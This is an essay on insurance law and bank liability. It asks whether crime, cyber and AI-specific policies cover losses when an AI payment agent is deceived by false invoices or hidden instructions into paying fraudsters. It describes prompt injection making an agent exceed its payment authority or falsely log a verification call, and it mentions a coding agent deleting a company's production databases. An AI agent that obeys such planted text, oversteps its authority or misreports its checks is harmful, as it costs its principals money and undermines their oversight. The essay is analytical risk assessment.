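The insurer would do better to argue that the company itself parted with the money, because it gave the agent access to its account and standing permission to pay invoices. A firm that pays rent by standing order pays voluntarily every month, even if nobody thinks about the payment on the day. Judge Gibney's reasoning supports this argument, because he relied on the employee's general authority to make such transfers and disregarded the fact that her boss had not requested the one in dispute. On this view, the agent is only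 the company's means of paying, so it doesn't matter whether the agent has a will of its own.

But the exclusion also requires that a fraudulent trick induced the voluntary parting. The company gave its standing permission before the fraudster appeared, and the later trick worked on software. The company can therefore argue that its decision to give permission was voluntary but not induced by fraud, and that the payment, which fraud did induce, was not voluntary.

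This is probably the company's best argument, but a court might reject it as too clever, especially since it would give better insurance cover to a firm that let software make payments unsupervised than to one that employed a bookkeeper.

The terms of the permission should also matter. If the company told the agent to pay known suppliers using only their stored bank details, it never agreed to a payment to a new account. The company would then resemble the dealer who handed over the keys so that a customer could hear the engine. If the company let the agent accept new bank details from incoming emails, the permission would be more like a standing order. As with computer fraud cover, hidden text would help the company more than a false email would. The reason here is that hidden text could make the agent ignore a limit on its authority.

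Courts read ambiguous policy wording against the insurer, and the rule is especially strict for exclusions. The insured company only has to show that its reading is reasonable, not that it is the best one. South Carolina law places the burden of proving an exclusion on the insurer, and Illinois law requires that an exclusion's application be "clear and free from doubt".

Conflicting clauses can also make a policy ambiguous. The South Carolina court discussed *Morris James*, a 2013 Delaware case in which a law firm deposited a client's forged cheque and wired money on the client's instructions. The policy's forgery clause covered the loss but its false-pretence exclusion ruled it out, so the Delaware court found for the firm. Speights could not use this argument because his forgery cover applied to written promises of payment, and the hacker's email and invoice were demands for payment.

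However, a new kind of fact does not make old wording ambiguous. The South Carolina court refused to "torture" ordinary language to create cover, and was not persuaded that it should delay judgment on the ground that the issues were new in the state. But both that court and Judge Gibney were ruling on a human's decision. A company whose agent was deceived has a more reasonable alternative reading than the insureds in those cases, and its chances seem better.

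### When a deceived agent may be better covered than a deceived clerk

The company's argument is stronger under the exclusion in Aqua Star's case. Lawyers use "natural person" to mean a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. If the agent read the fraudster's email, changed the stored bank details and sent the money, no natural person entered the false data. Read literally, the exclusion would apply to a deceived clerk but not to an agent that made the same mistake.

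The insurer would rely on the words "directly or indirectly". Authorised employees wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the bank, so the loss arguably resulted indirectly from data they entered. But authorised people set up practically every business computer system, so an exclusion that applied on that basis would leave little of the computer fraud cover. The Seventh Circuit recognised that an exclusion creates an ambiguity if it swallows the cover.

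Human approval could remove this advantage. At Aqua Star, the employees' input included authorising the four wires. If an employee clicked to approve the agent's payment, the insurer could argue that a natural person with authority had entered data. Perversely, the company might therefore have better cover without the human check. An insurer could avoid this result by extending the exclusion to software or by using a separate exclusion that names AI.

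Other parts of the policy could also bar the company's claim. American Tooling's policy excluded losses from "fraudulent documents" used as source material in preparing Electronic Data. That exclusion does not mention a natural person, and a false invoice read by an agent fits it fairly well. But the Sixth Circuit held that it did not apply to the impostor's emails because the treasurer had entered instructions, not Electronic Data. An agent's payment order is also an instruction to a computer, so the company would have a good argument against the exclusion in a court that followed that decision.

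American Tooling's insurer also cited an exclusion for money surrendered in an exchange or purchase. The court rejected this argument because the impostor had supplied nothing and American Tooling was paying for goods from its real supplier. A company whose AI agent ordered goods from a fake shop might have more difficulty overcoming the exclusion, since the payment would have been intended as a purchase from the fraudster. ISO's computer fraud cover has a similar exclusion.

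ISO's authorised-access exclusion is broader than the one in Aqua Star's policy because it applies to fraudulent entries by any "person or organization" with authorised access. An AI agent is neither, but the insurer could argue that the company is an organisation and made the entry through its agent. The company has a good argument that the agent is part of the system that the fraudster's text entered, rather than a user with access to it, because ISO's definition of "computer system" includes applications software.

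The difference between a clerk and an AI agent is clearest in ISO's exclusion for fraudulent instructions, which applies to losses that result when an "employee" or "financial institution" acts on a false instruction to transfer money. ISO defines an employee as a natural person, so the exclusion applies to a clerk who follows a fraudster's email but not to an AI agent that does the same.

The insurer could rely on the other half of the exclusion, because the company's bank is a financial institution and it acted on the agent's payment order. The company would answer that the order was genuine even though the invoice was fake. If a court disagreed, the exclusion might still not apply, because it has an exception for losses that the funds transfer fraud clause covers. But that clause requires someone other than the company to have issued the order, so the company would lose if a court found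 that the order was fraudulent but that its own agent had issued it.

### Whether a machine can be deceived

English criminal law has faced a similar problem. The old offence of obtaining property by deception required deceiving a human mind, which made it awkward to prosecute someone who had given false information to a machine. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 replaced it with offences that include fraud by false representation. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications (with or without human intervention)". A fraudster who sends a false invoice to a company's AI agent can therefore commit fraud even if no human reads it. Hidden text would probably count too, because the subsection covers anything that implies a representation, and the text implies that the account belongs to the supplier.

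Under the Act, a fraudster commits the offence by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain by it or to cause a loss. The offence no longer requires anyone to believe the lie, so the Act applies without settling whether a machine can be deceived.

A voluntary-parting exclusion applies only if someone on the victim's side was induced to give up property willingly. A statute about a fraudster's guilt does not establish what an insurer and its customer meant by the exclusion's wording, and a US court would apply state contract law. Even a British court would start with the policy's wording, although a policy could adopt the Act's definition.

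US insurance cases already treat computer fraud and voluntariness as separate questions. The Sixth Circuit described the manipulation of InComm's telephone computers as computer fraud without having to decide whether the machines had acted voluntarily.

Arguing that nobody was deceived helps the company avoid the voluntary-parting exclusion but weakens its claim under the social engineering cover. If the insurer argues that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the company, it supports the exclusion but also strengthens the social engineering claim. A careful lawyer for the company would claim for computer fraud first and rely on the social engineering cover only as an alternative.

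## Social engineering cover, its low limits and its verification conditions

Social engineering cover insures losses that are otherwise excluded as voluntary parting or fraudulent instructions. The insured does not have to show that anyone interfered with its computers. But the limits are low, and many policies pay only if the insured checked the instruction before sending the money. Some also require that an employee believed the fraudster, a condition that may be hard to meet if only software read the message.

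### Why insurers sell it separately

Wilson explains in *ISO's "Fraudulent Impersonation" Crime Endorsement* that standard US property and crime policies traditionally left out losses from tricks and scams as a business risk. Insurers presumably reasoned as they did about car dealers who trusted the wrong customers.

As these frauds became more common, insurers sold some of the cover back. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Chubb had created an endorsement (an add-on that changes a policy's terms) for companies whose employees were tricked into paying a supposed vendor or client. It offered up to $250,000 per occurrence, and sometimes more. ISO issued an optional endorsement in 2015. In 2022 it moved this cover into its main crime forms under the name "fraudulent impersonation" and, as Verisk explains, extended it to false requests to change a supplier's bank details. The cover is still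 a separate insuring agreement, so the insurer can set its price, limit and conditions without changing the rest of the policy.

Caps on social engineering cover have stayed low. In 2026 Ward and Smith put the common range at $25,000 to $250,000, and DeField and colleagues say crime policies often cap this cover at $250,000 or less. Chubb was already offering $250,000 in 2014. The $100,000 sublimit in the company case is within the common range. A firm that regularly sends large sums can buy excess cover, which pays for losses above the sublimit and can bring total cover into the millions.

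### Whom the fraudster must impersonate, and how

Most of these clauses cover only fraud by someone posing as an employee, client or vendor of the insured, and courts have applied that list strictly. PropertyCasualty360's *Court* (2026) describes *Gore v. Spinnaker*, in which a man calling himself David Casteel hired a law firm to collect a debt. The firm deposited a cheque for the supposed debt, deducted its fees and wired $158,425 where he told it to, and then the cheque bounced. The real Casteel had never been a client of the firm. Its policy covered only instructions purporting to come from someone who already exchanged goods or services with it, so the federal court found no cover.

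The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a Florida settlement company for a similar reason in *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022). Star Title had wired money to a fraudster posing as the lender that held a house seller's mortgage. The lender was the seller's business contact, not Star Title's, so it was neither a client nor a vendor.

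The company case passes this test if the fraudster posed as an existing supplier. The Insurance Services Office's *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021), which took effect in 2022, also requires that a "vendor" have supplied the insured under a written agreement. If a company lets its agent find new suppliers and the agent pays a fraudster posing as a business the company has never dealt with, the loss is not covered, because that business is not the company's vendor.

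Policies also differ on how the false instruction must arrive. The law firm's policy required one "transmitted via email". Star Title's policy covered phone calls, texts and any other electronic instruction, and ISO's wording covers any electronic means or writing. A false invoice sent by email meets this condition in all three, but text planted on a web page would not meet it in the law firm's policy.

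Hidden text raises a further problem because it may not impersonate anybody. In the company case, the invoice appears to come from the supplier, and a court could treat the text inside it as part of the supplier's supposed instruction. But an attacker might write the text to look like a message from the agent's developer, or give no source at all. The insurer can then argue that nobody posed as a vendor, client or employee. Hidden text therefore helps the company's computer fraud claim but can hurt its social engineering claim, while an ordinary email with new bank details has the opposite effect.

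### Whether a human must have sent the instruction

Wells, who works for the insurance broker WTW, advises companies in *AI-driven fraud and corporate crime* (February 2026) to confirm that their policy does not require the fraudulent instruction to come from a "natural person". Criminals now use AI to write and send false messages, and an insurer could argue that such a message came from a machine.

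Some policies specify that the impersonator is a natural person. The Travelers policy in *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2022) covered cases where an employee or authorised person was misled "by a natural person impersonating" a vendor, client or colleague. Other forms use broader terms. ISO refers to "an imposter", and a US form for nonprofits from Victor Insurance refers to "a person purporting to be" a vendor, client or employee.

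I don't expect this wording to defeat many claims, because a human criminal usually started the software. Wells also reports that crime insurers say the use of AI won't affect claims that are otherwise covered.

 This question is the same whether the fraudster's message reached a clerk or an agent.

### Whether an employee must have believed it

The harder requirement for a company with an AI agent to meet is that an employee was deceived. The law firm's policy covered loss resulting from an "employee's good faith reliance" on the instruction. Star Title's policy required that "Your employee" be misled and that a false statement be "relied upon by an employee". Chubb similarly describes an impostor who "persuades an employee to authorize a transfer of funds".

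If the agent read the invoice and paid it alone, no employee relied on the fraudster's instruction. The company's finance manager may have relied on the agent, but she never saw the instruction. The agent is not an employee either. Crime policies commonly define an employee as a natural person. Star Title's policy had no definition, but that helps the company little, because the Eleventh Circuit turned to dictionaries, one of which describes an employee as "someone who works in the service of another person" under a contract of hire. Both that court and the one in Gore's case refused to stretch plain wording to cover a fraud that the insured had reasonably expected to be covered. If the policy requires an employee to have relied on the instruction, the company's claim probably fails unless a person approved the payment.

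ISO's wording is better for the company. Its form covers loss from "you having acted in good faith reliance" on a false instruction, and "you" means the insured business. A company can act only through someone or something else, so if it has chosen to act through software, the software's reliance is arguably the company's own. The form also uses "employee" where it means one, as in the agreement on employee theft, which suggests "you" is broader.

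The insurer could cite PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015), a commentary on the earlier endorsement. That endorsement also referred to "your" good faith, but the commentary describes the cover as applying when an employee is deceived. However, in 2015 there was hardly anyone other than an employee to deceive.

The "good faith" requirement mainly excludes an insured that suspected the fraud or took part in it. A program may have no honest beliefs, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the program wasn't acting dishonestly and nobody at the company knew that anything was wrong.

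### Call-back verification

Many policies make checking the instruction a condition precedent, so the insurer owes nothing unless the insured checked it before paying. The usual check is a phone call-back, which should reach the real supplier through a channel the fraudster does not control.

The 2015 ISO endorsement let the insured choose whether to verify every transfer instruction, only those above a set amount, or none. The 2022 form removes that choice and requires the insured to make "a reasonable effort to verify, but not through email", either with the vendor or with an authorised person at its own firm other than the one who supposedly sent the request. The insured must also record the result before sending any money.

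Other insurers are more specific about who must verify a transfer request and what proof they want. Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020), a Canadian form, requires that "an Employee verified the Transfer Instruction" by a pre-arranged call-back or another established procedure. The organisation must log the check and supply a recording or other evidence with its claim. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe*, some policies require verification through a different channel from the one used for the request.

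The Children's Place, a retailer, lost a claim under this cover in New Jersey because it did not allege that it had phoned a supplier to verify new payment details. It alleged that a hacker had intercepted its emails with the Thai clothing supplier and obtained the form on which suppliers give those details. The hacker entered his own bank account, changed the supplier's contact information and sent the form to the retailer, which made two payments totalling $967,714 in July 2017. The policy required the retailer to verify new details by calling the supplier "at a predetermined telephone number".

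The retailer argued that the condition made the cover worthless, because if it had successfully verified the details, there would have been no fraud to insure. In *The Childrens Place, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Company*, Judge Esther Salas agreed that requiring successful verification would be absurd, and read the condition as requiring only an attempt. But the retailer had not alleged that it made one, so she dismissed this part of the claim, with permission to amend it. She allowed the computer fraud claim, which did not depend on a call, to go ahead.

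An attempt to verify can therefore be enough, even if it fails to catch the fraud. It is less clear how persistent the caller has to be. The chief executive of SJ Computers phoned a vendor about changed bank details, left a voicemail and paid before anyone called back. Travelers accepted his company's social engineering claim, but an insurer whose policy requires a "reasonable effort" might argue he should have waited.

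### Whether the agent's own check would count

If the agent in the company case noticed the new account number and tried to confirm it, that would not satisfy Intact's wording, which requires an employee to do the verifying. The ISO and Great American forms put the duty on "you". If the company can rely on an instruction through its agent, it can presumably verify one the same way, and an insurer that accepted the reliance would struggle to reject the verification.

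ISO requires verification with the vendor or an authorised person. Software is good at comparing documents, but matching an invoice to a purchase order does not meet this requirement because it involves neither of them. Star Title's staff compared documents thoroughly. One employee matched the emailed payment details against a faxed copy, which was also false, and another matched the printed instructions against the company's software. The trial court found that they had not tried to verify the instructions under the company's procedures, although the appeals court did not need to decide that point.

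The policyholder would have a much better argument for cover if its agent phoned the supplier on the stored number, using a synthetic voice, and got an answer from the supplier's staff. That number must be the one on file before the fraudster made contact. The Children's Place fraudster had changed the contact details as well as the account, and an agent that accepted both changes would end up calling the fraudster.

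Proving that a verification call took place could also be difficult. An agent controlled by hidden text might log a call it never made, so an insurer might reasonably want the phone company's record or a recording.

Star Title's policy required the insured to follow its own internal procedures, which seems to let a company assign the check to software. But insurers ask about those procedures before they sell the policy, and DeField and colleagues warn that a wrong answer on the application can lead to a denied claim. A company that said its staff phone suppliers, and later gave that task to an AI agent, should tell its insurer. Following its own procedures may also not be enough if the policy prescribes different ones, a problem that Miller Nash's *Scam Likely* describes for banks.

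The safest course for this cover is to have the agent refer any change of bank details to an employee, who phones the supplier and records the answer before approving the payment. This meets every policy wording above and means that an employee relied on the instruction. But the employee's approval could weaken the company's larger computer fraud claim.

### What the company case pays

| How the claim is resolved | Insurer pays | Company bears |
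|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud, with the full $1,000,000 limit | $225,000 | $25,000 |
| Social engineering, with any required check made | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Social engineering only, with a required check not made | $0 | $250,000 |

The middle row assumes that the deductible is subtracted from the loss before the sublimit applies. ISO and Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage* (2020) both provide for this order. Subtracting the $25,000 deductible from the $250,000 loss leaves $225,000, which the sublimit reduces to $100,000. A policy that subtracted the deductible from the sublimit instead would pay $75,000.

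Some policies would pay nothing even if the company had made the call. DeField and colleagues give the example of a cyber policy with a $100,000 sublimit and a $1 million retention, the amount of loss the insured must bear before the insurer pays. The company's loss would never reach that retention.

Money recovered later also changes the result. Under the ISO form, recoveries go first to the insured, for covered loss above what the insurer paid, and then to the insurer. If the insurer had paid $100,000 under the social engineering cover and the company later recovered $80,000, the company would keep all of it, less the cost of recovering it. If the insurer had instead paid $225,000 under the computer fraud cover, the $80,000 would go to the insurer.

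SJ Computers had a policy that covered up to $1,000,000 for computer fraud and $100,000 for social engineering. It lost $593,555 and claimed for social engineering. After noticing the higher limit for computer fraud, it argued that the loss was computer fraud because the fraudster had hacked an employee's email account to forward the false invoices. The federal district court in Minnesota rejected this argument. The policy made the two covers mutually exclusive, and the judge wrote that SJ Computers "was right the first time". A company whose AI agent was deceived should consider which cover applies before it files anything.

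The ISO form gives such a company some protection against being refused under both covers. Its 2022 exclusion for fraudulent instructions now extends beyond employees and banks to any "other person or entity" that acts on one. The insurer can argue that the company is an entity and acted through its agent. But if the agent's act is the company's act, then the company also relied on the instruction, as the social engineering agreement requires. The insurer therefore can't easily use this argument to refuse both covers, although the company could still receive nothing if a check was missed or the agreement doesn't cover that kind of impersonation.

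The Travelers policy offers no such protection. Its social engineering cover requires a misled employee or authorised person, and an agent is probably neither. Its computer fraud cover excludes false documents or instructions used as a source "to enter Electronic Data or send instructions", and this exclusion doesn't mention people. An earlier exclusion did not cover sending instructions, which is partly why Travelers lost to American Tooling. If an agent read a false invoice and sent a payment order, the company might recover nothing under either cover, although it would have received $100,000 if a clerk had made the same mistake.

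## AI exclusions and insurance written for AI agents

The clauses considered so far do not mention AI, so a dispute over a deceived agent depends on the meaning of words such as "employee" and "natural person". Since 2025, some insurers have written clauses that exclude losses involving AI, while others have written clauses confirming that existing cover still applies when a fraudster uses AI. A few companies also sell policies specifically for AI failures. None of the examples below plainly covers an agent that sends its deployer's own money to a fraudster.

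### Which policies the exclusions attach to

ISO's three AI endorsements, which insurers can choose whether to add, took effect in January 2026. They modify general liability insurance, which pays when someone sues a business over an injury, damaged property or a wrong such as libel. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, introduced a much broader exclusion for other kinds of liability insurance.

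| Exclusion | Insurance it modifies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
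| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Liability arising from almost any use, deployment or development of AI |

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes ISO's definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". An agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet that definition. But none of these exclusions affects the $250,000 in the company case. Liability insurance pays what a business owes to others, and it did not cover money stolen from the business itself even before insurers added the exclusions.

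The exclusions could still hurt the company indirectly. An agent's supplier might carry errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a firm's work was negligent. If that policy had Berkley's exclusion, the company could win damages from the supplier that the supplier's insurer would not pay.

An AI exclusion in a crime policy would be far more serious. Big I's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* and Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* both report that sweeping exclusions have begun to appear in crime cover. The evidence is thinner than for liability policies. Both articles use Berkley's wording as an example. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that Berkley intended that wording for the three kinds of liability insurance in the table.

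Berkley's wording excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", no matter who used the AI. If an insurer put this wording into the company's crime policy, the company would probably recover nothing for its agent's payment. A firm with no AI of its own could also lose cover if a fraudster cloned its finance director's voice to deceive a clerk.

Another exclusion applies only when the insured uses generative AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) criticises its wording as very broad. In a crime policy, it would exclude the agent's mistake but leave the clerk's covered, the reverse of the result under the Travelers exclusion for data entered by a natural person. The company's one remaining argument would be that the exclusion doesn't apply to its own loss, which is what a crime policy covers, because the wording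 refers to any "claim, wrongful act, damages or defense costs", terms that mostly belong to lawsuits.

It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's endorsements, did not know how many had adopted them by July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects some version of the exclusions to appear in most lines of insurance. She also thinks competition will limit their use, since nearly every business now uses AI and a policy that excludes it is hard to sell.

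ISO has also submitted a revision of its cyber insurance forms, with a proposed start date of April 1, 2027. The notices listed by PropertyCasualty360 (2026) and Sugrim (2026) mention three new endorsements but not their subject.

### Cyber policies that confirm cover

Many cyber policies cover some payment fraud, and cyber insurers have mostly chosen to confirm that AI does not change this. They were responding to cases like that of Arup, a British engineering firm where an employee in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call on which every colleague was a deepfake. John Farley of the broker Gallagher said in *Ill-Fitting AI Coverage* (Banham, 2025) that many cyber insurers were adding statements that they cover such incidents.

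Coalition, a cyber insurer, advertises that it has no AI exclusions. Its *How AI risk is covered* pairs traditional claims with AI-driven ones. In one AI-driven claim, an employee gets a phone call in the cloned voice of a known vendor and pays a fraudulent account. In another, an employee wires money after a deepfake video call with the chief financial officer. Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) describes an employee who transferred $100,000 after hearing an AI-generated voice. In all three examples, the fraudster uses AI to trick a person, not an AI agent.

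In Coalition's example of prompt injection, the attacker steals customer data, and the insurance covers breach response costs, such as finding out what happened and notifying people. Coalition's policy defines a security failure to include AI-specific events, so a company whose agent obeyed hidden text might have little trouble showing that it suffered one. To get the $250,000 back, it would still need the funds transfer clause, and Coalition's examples do not show whether that clause applies when no employee was deceived.

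The company could cite Coalition's statement that AI is "a tool of the business" even when it acts autonomously. This supports the argument that anyone who deceives the agent has deceived the business, which is similar to the argument based on the word "you" in ISO's social engineering clause. But Coalition says its examples do not guarantee cover, and a court would start with the policy.

Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for companies buying insurance, lists fraudulent instruction and impersonation as crime exposures. It also warns that attackers can manipulate the documents and prompts an AI system relies on. In one of its scenarios, a finance tool generates payments to the wrong beneficiary. Chubb classes this as an operational error, says that whether crime insurance covers it "depends", and expects the likely dispute to be over whether the event was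 fraud or error. Many crime policies do not cover pure error.

Under that distinction, tricking an agent into paying is fraud, but the company would have to prove that the agent was tricked. If the hidden text was on a web page that the fraudster has since taken down, the payment may look like a software mistake. Chubb also advises buyers to check whether AI output counts as an "instruction" under their crime policy. That could matter because the funds transfer clause depends on who issued the instruction to the bank.

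Even when an insurer confirms cover, the payout can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million cyber programme that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also notes that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases, and nobody had broken in. The company case does involve an attacker, but he never gets into the system either.

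### Policies sold for AI failures

A few specialist firms sell insurance written for AI, either as an addition to a cyber policy or as a stand-alone policy. The stand-alone policies have limits of up to $50 million, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). They cover hallucinations, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage, but the paper does not list stolen funds among the covered losses. These policies are also expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

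Testudo planned to launch through the Lloyd's of London market at the end of 2025. Its policy is "claims-made", meaning that it responds to claims that others bring against the insured while the policy runs. Big I says its triggers include financial loss that a third party suffers because of errors in AI output. If a bookkeeping firm's agent paid a fraudster with a client's money, the client would be a third party and the firm might have cover. If a company's agent paid a fraudster with the company's own money, there would be no third-party claim for the policy to cover.

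Banham describes Armilla's product, introduced with Lloyd's, as a liability policy too. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, also sells AI insurance, and its head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back cover that exclusions have removed from their other policies. A company that wants protection for payments should ask any of these insurers for a clause covering its own money, and for wording that applies even when only software relied on the false instruction.

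### A proposed insurance system for agents

Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover agents openly, with total limits for large companies in the billions of dollars by 2030. Their July 2026 report has contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, and describes eight parts such a market would need. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a safety standard for agents and would gain if insurers relied on one.

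Three of the parts come before any policy is sold. Insurers would pool their records of incidents and near misses so that they can learn from one another's claims. Risk modellers would estimate how much a failure at a shared AI supplier could cost across thousands of policies. Standards bodies would write requirements that an auditor can test, and revise them often enough to keep up with new attacks.

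The next three steps concern the sale. The insurer drafts a contract that defines which AI losses it covers. It then examines the company's agent, checking, for example, whether the agent recommends payments or makes them, and has testers try to break it. Finally, the insurer sets a price. After the sale, it keeps testing the agent and tracks how much the company uses it. If something goes wrong, specialists stop the agent, and investigators use its logs to work out what happened. Their findings go back into the pooled records.

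Pricing holds the rest together, and the report gives a schematic formula for it:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a typical incident, and exposure is how much the agent does. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that many customers will claim at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent pays 20,000 invoices a year, one invoice in a million leads to a successful fraud, and the average fraud costs $250,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. Multiplying this by 0.8 for the agent's safeguards, 1.5 for the finance sector and 1.25 for the accumulation loading gives $7,500. A profit margin of 25% of the premium then brings the premium to $10,000.

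The one-in-a-million figure is the least reliable number here. Insurers can't yet estimate it from claims records, because they have few claims involving agents and often don't label the ones they have. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in ordinary policies that never mention AI. Old claims would also be a poor guide, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

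The report instead proposes running an agent on realistic work and counting its failures, which would measure the current system rather than last year's. This seems reasonable for errors but weaker for fraud, because an agent that handles 10,000 ordinary invoices correctly may still fail on one written by a criminal who has studied it. Attack tests, known as red teaming, address fraud more directly, but the report uses them mainly to estimate how large a loss could be. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many criminals try, which could change within days of someone publishing a method that works.

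Insurers have priced new dangers with little data before. Nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved to be of the right order of magnitude. But unlike most causes of reactor accidents, fraudsters adapt to defences.

Nobody has built the whole system. The report's main new measurement compares an index of public AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about four and a half times each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The report warns that the data are noisy and cover a short period. The incident index also mixes many kinds of harm, so it doesn't show whether payment fraud against agents is becoming rarer.

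The plan assumes that rival insurers will share data, although the report says competition discourages them from doing so. It also depends on AI providers passing on information about how their customers use AI, and on test results predicting real losses.

### Automatic payouts from a deposit

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a much narrower scheme in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, and they built it. The company running an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules, and backs the promise with a deposit. This arrangement is closer to a warranty than to ordinary insurance, because the money comes from the company and customers don't pool the risk.

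One of the rules they implemented limits payments to approved merchants and to a maximum amount. In the shopper case it would work like this:

1. The provider records the rule and a fixed payout on a blockchain, a public ledger that it can't later alter, and deposits a reserve there.
2. As the agent works, software records each action it takes. The shopper's device receives a signed code that will reveal any later change to the record.
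3. When nothing arrives, the shopper files a claim and puts up a small bond to discourage baseless claims.
4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which checks it against the codes and applies the rule.
5. If the agent paid an unapproved merchant, the ledger's software pays the shopper and returns the bond. The shopper also wins if the provider sends no record or an altered one. If the agent kept to the rule, the provider gets the bond.

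The verifier checks only where the money went, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can be deceived or whether it parted with the money voluntarily. Hua and colleagues note that such a rule could have caught the payment from Grok's wallet and Lobstar Wilde's mistaken one. It might not catch a payment to a fraudster's copy of a shop if the record contains only the shop's name, since the fraudster would have copied that too.

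The researchers tested the system's detection on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. It caught 451 of the 709 runs in which an agent broke a rule, or 63.6%. After they changed two of the test setups to record things like user approval in a structured form, the figure rose to 79.8%. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a violation.

The results most relevant to fraud come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can make agents send money or data to an attacker. The system caught 94.4% of successful attacks on one model and 91.9% on another. The rules in this test were lists of permitted recipients, so a payment to anyone else was easy to spot. These lists also caused most of the false alarms. In one, the system flagged an email to a user's wife because her address was not on the list, even though the user had typed it into the request.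 A company that tells its agent in a chat message to pay a new supplier could have the same problem.

These figures assume that the provider installs the recording software honestly, that the agent can't tamper with it, and that the verifier is competent and neutral. The payout is also a fixed sum, so under the same promise, a shopper who lost $300 and a company that lost $250,000 would receive the same amount.

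Hua and colleagues accept that a user may trick the agent on purpose and collect the payout, since an agent should keep its rules even then. But a shopper who set up a fake shop and steered the agent to it would get the $300 back as the shop's owner and the payout as the victim. An ordinary insurer would investigate that claim and refuse it, but a provider that pays automatically would have to keep payouts small or choose its customers carefully.

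The researchers did not work out how large the reserve should be. In their example, a provider deposits one ether, Ethereum's currency, and promises to pay 0.1 ether per violation, which is enough for ten claims. If one trick worked on a hundred users, ninety would have to wait until someone added money.

### One attack, many claims

Ordinary insurers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 to fraud in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $1 million. If the frauds are unrelated, a year with more than twenty claims will occur less than once in 500 years, so $2 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

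Now suppose every deployer uses the same model, and the only danger is a single attack that works on all of them. Each deployer still has a 1% chance of a claim each year, and the average yearly cost is still $1 million. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year there are 1,000, costing $100 million. The insurer must keep that much money available, and its customers must pay the cost of doing so.

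The risk lies somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models businesses build on. Researchers have shown that some attacks work on many models, and that an injected instruction can spread from one agent to another, but no such attack has caused a major loss. Providers fix weaknesses quickly, and they offer several models that fail in different ways. Many developers also keep a second provider's model in reserve, which helps during an outage but probably not during a fraud, because an agent that obeys a false invoice appears to be working normally.

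An executive at the broker Aon, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Some insurers already exclude events in which a single AI failure affects many customers. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model.

Such an exclusion could defeat the purpose of buying AI insurance in the company case. If the agent obeyed hidden text in an invoice, the insurer could blame a weakness in the model, while the company could blame the way its supplier had connected the model to the bank. Investigators might settle the dispute by giving the same invoice to the model on its own, if someone had kept the logs. The company would have the most trouble claiming if the attack was widespread, because that would suggest a flaw in the model.

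The same trick can work on one company several times before anyone notices, and the payout then depends on whether the policy treats the payments as one loss or several. Suppose the agent in the company case paid five false invoices of $50,000 instead of one of $250,000, and the policy applies its deductible and social engineering sublimit to each occurrence. If the five payments count as one occurrence, the insurer pays the $100,000 sublimit. If they count separately, the company bears the first $25,000 of each and receives $125,000 in total. If there were ten invoices of $25,000 and each counted separately, the insurer would pay nothing, because no payment would exceed the deductible.

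## Bank liability when the payment was unauthorised

Banks in the UK, the EU and the US must generally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, although US businesses have much weaker protection than consumers. A refund could be worth more than an insurance claim because it has no sublimit and doesn't require the customer to have bought cover, which matters to the owner in the small-business case, who may have no crime policy. When an AI agent makes the payment using access that its deployer gave it, whether the bank must refund it depends on what the deployer's permission covered.

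### What permission to pay suppliers covers

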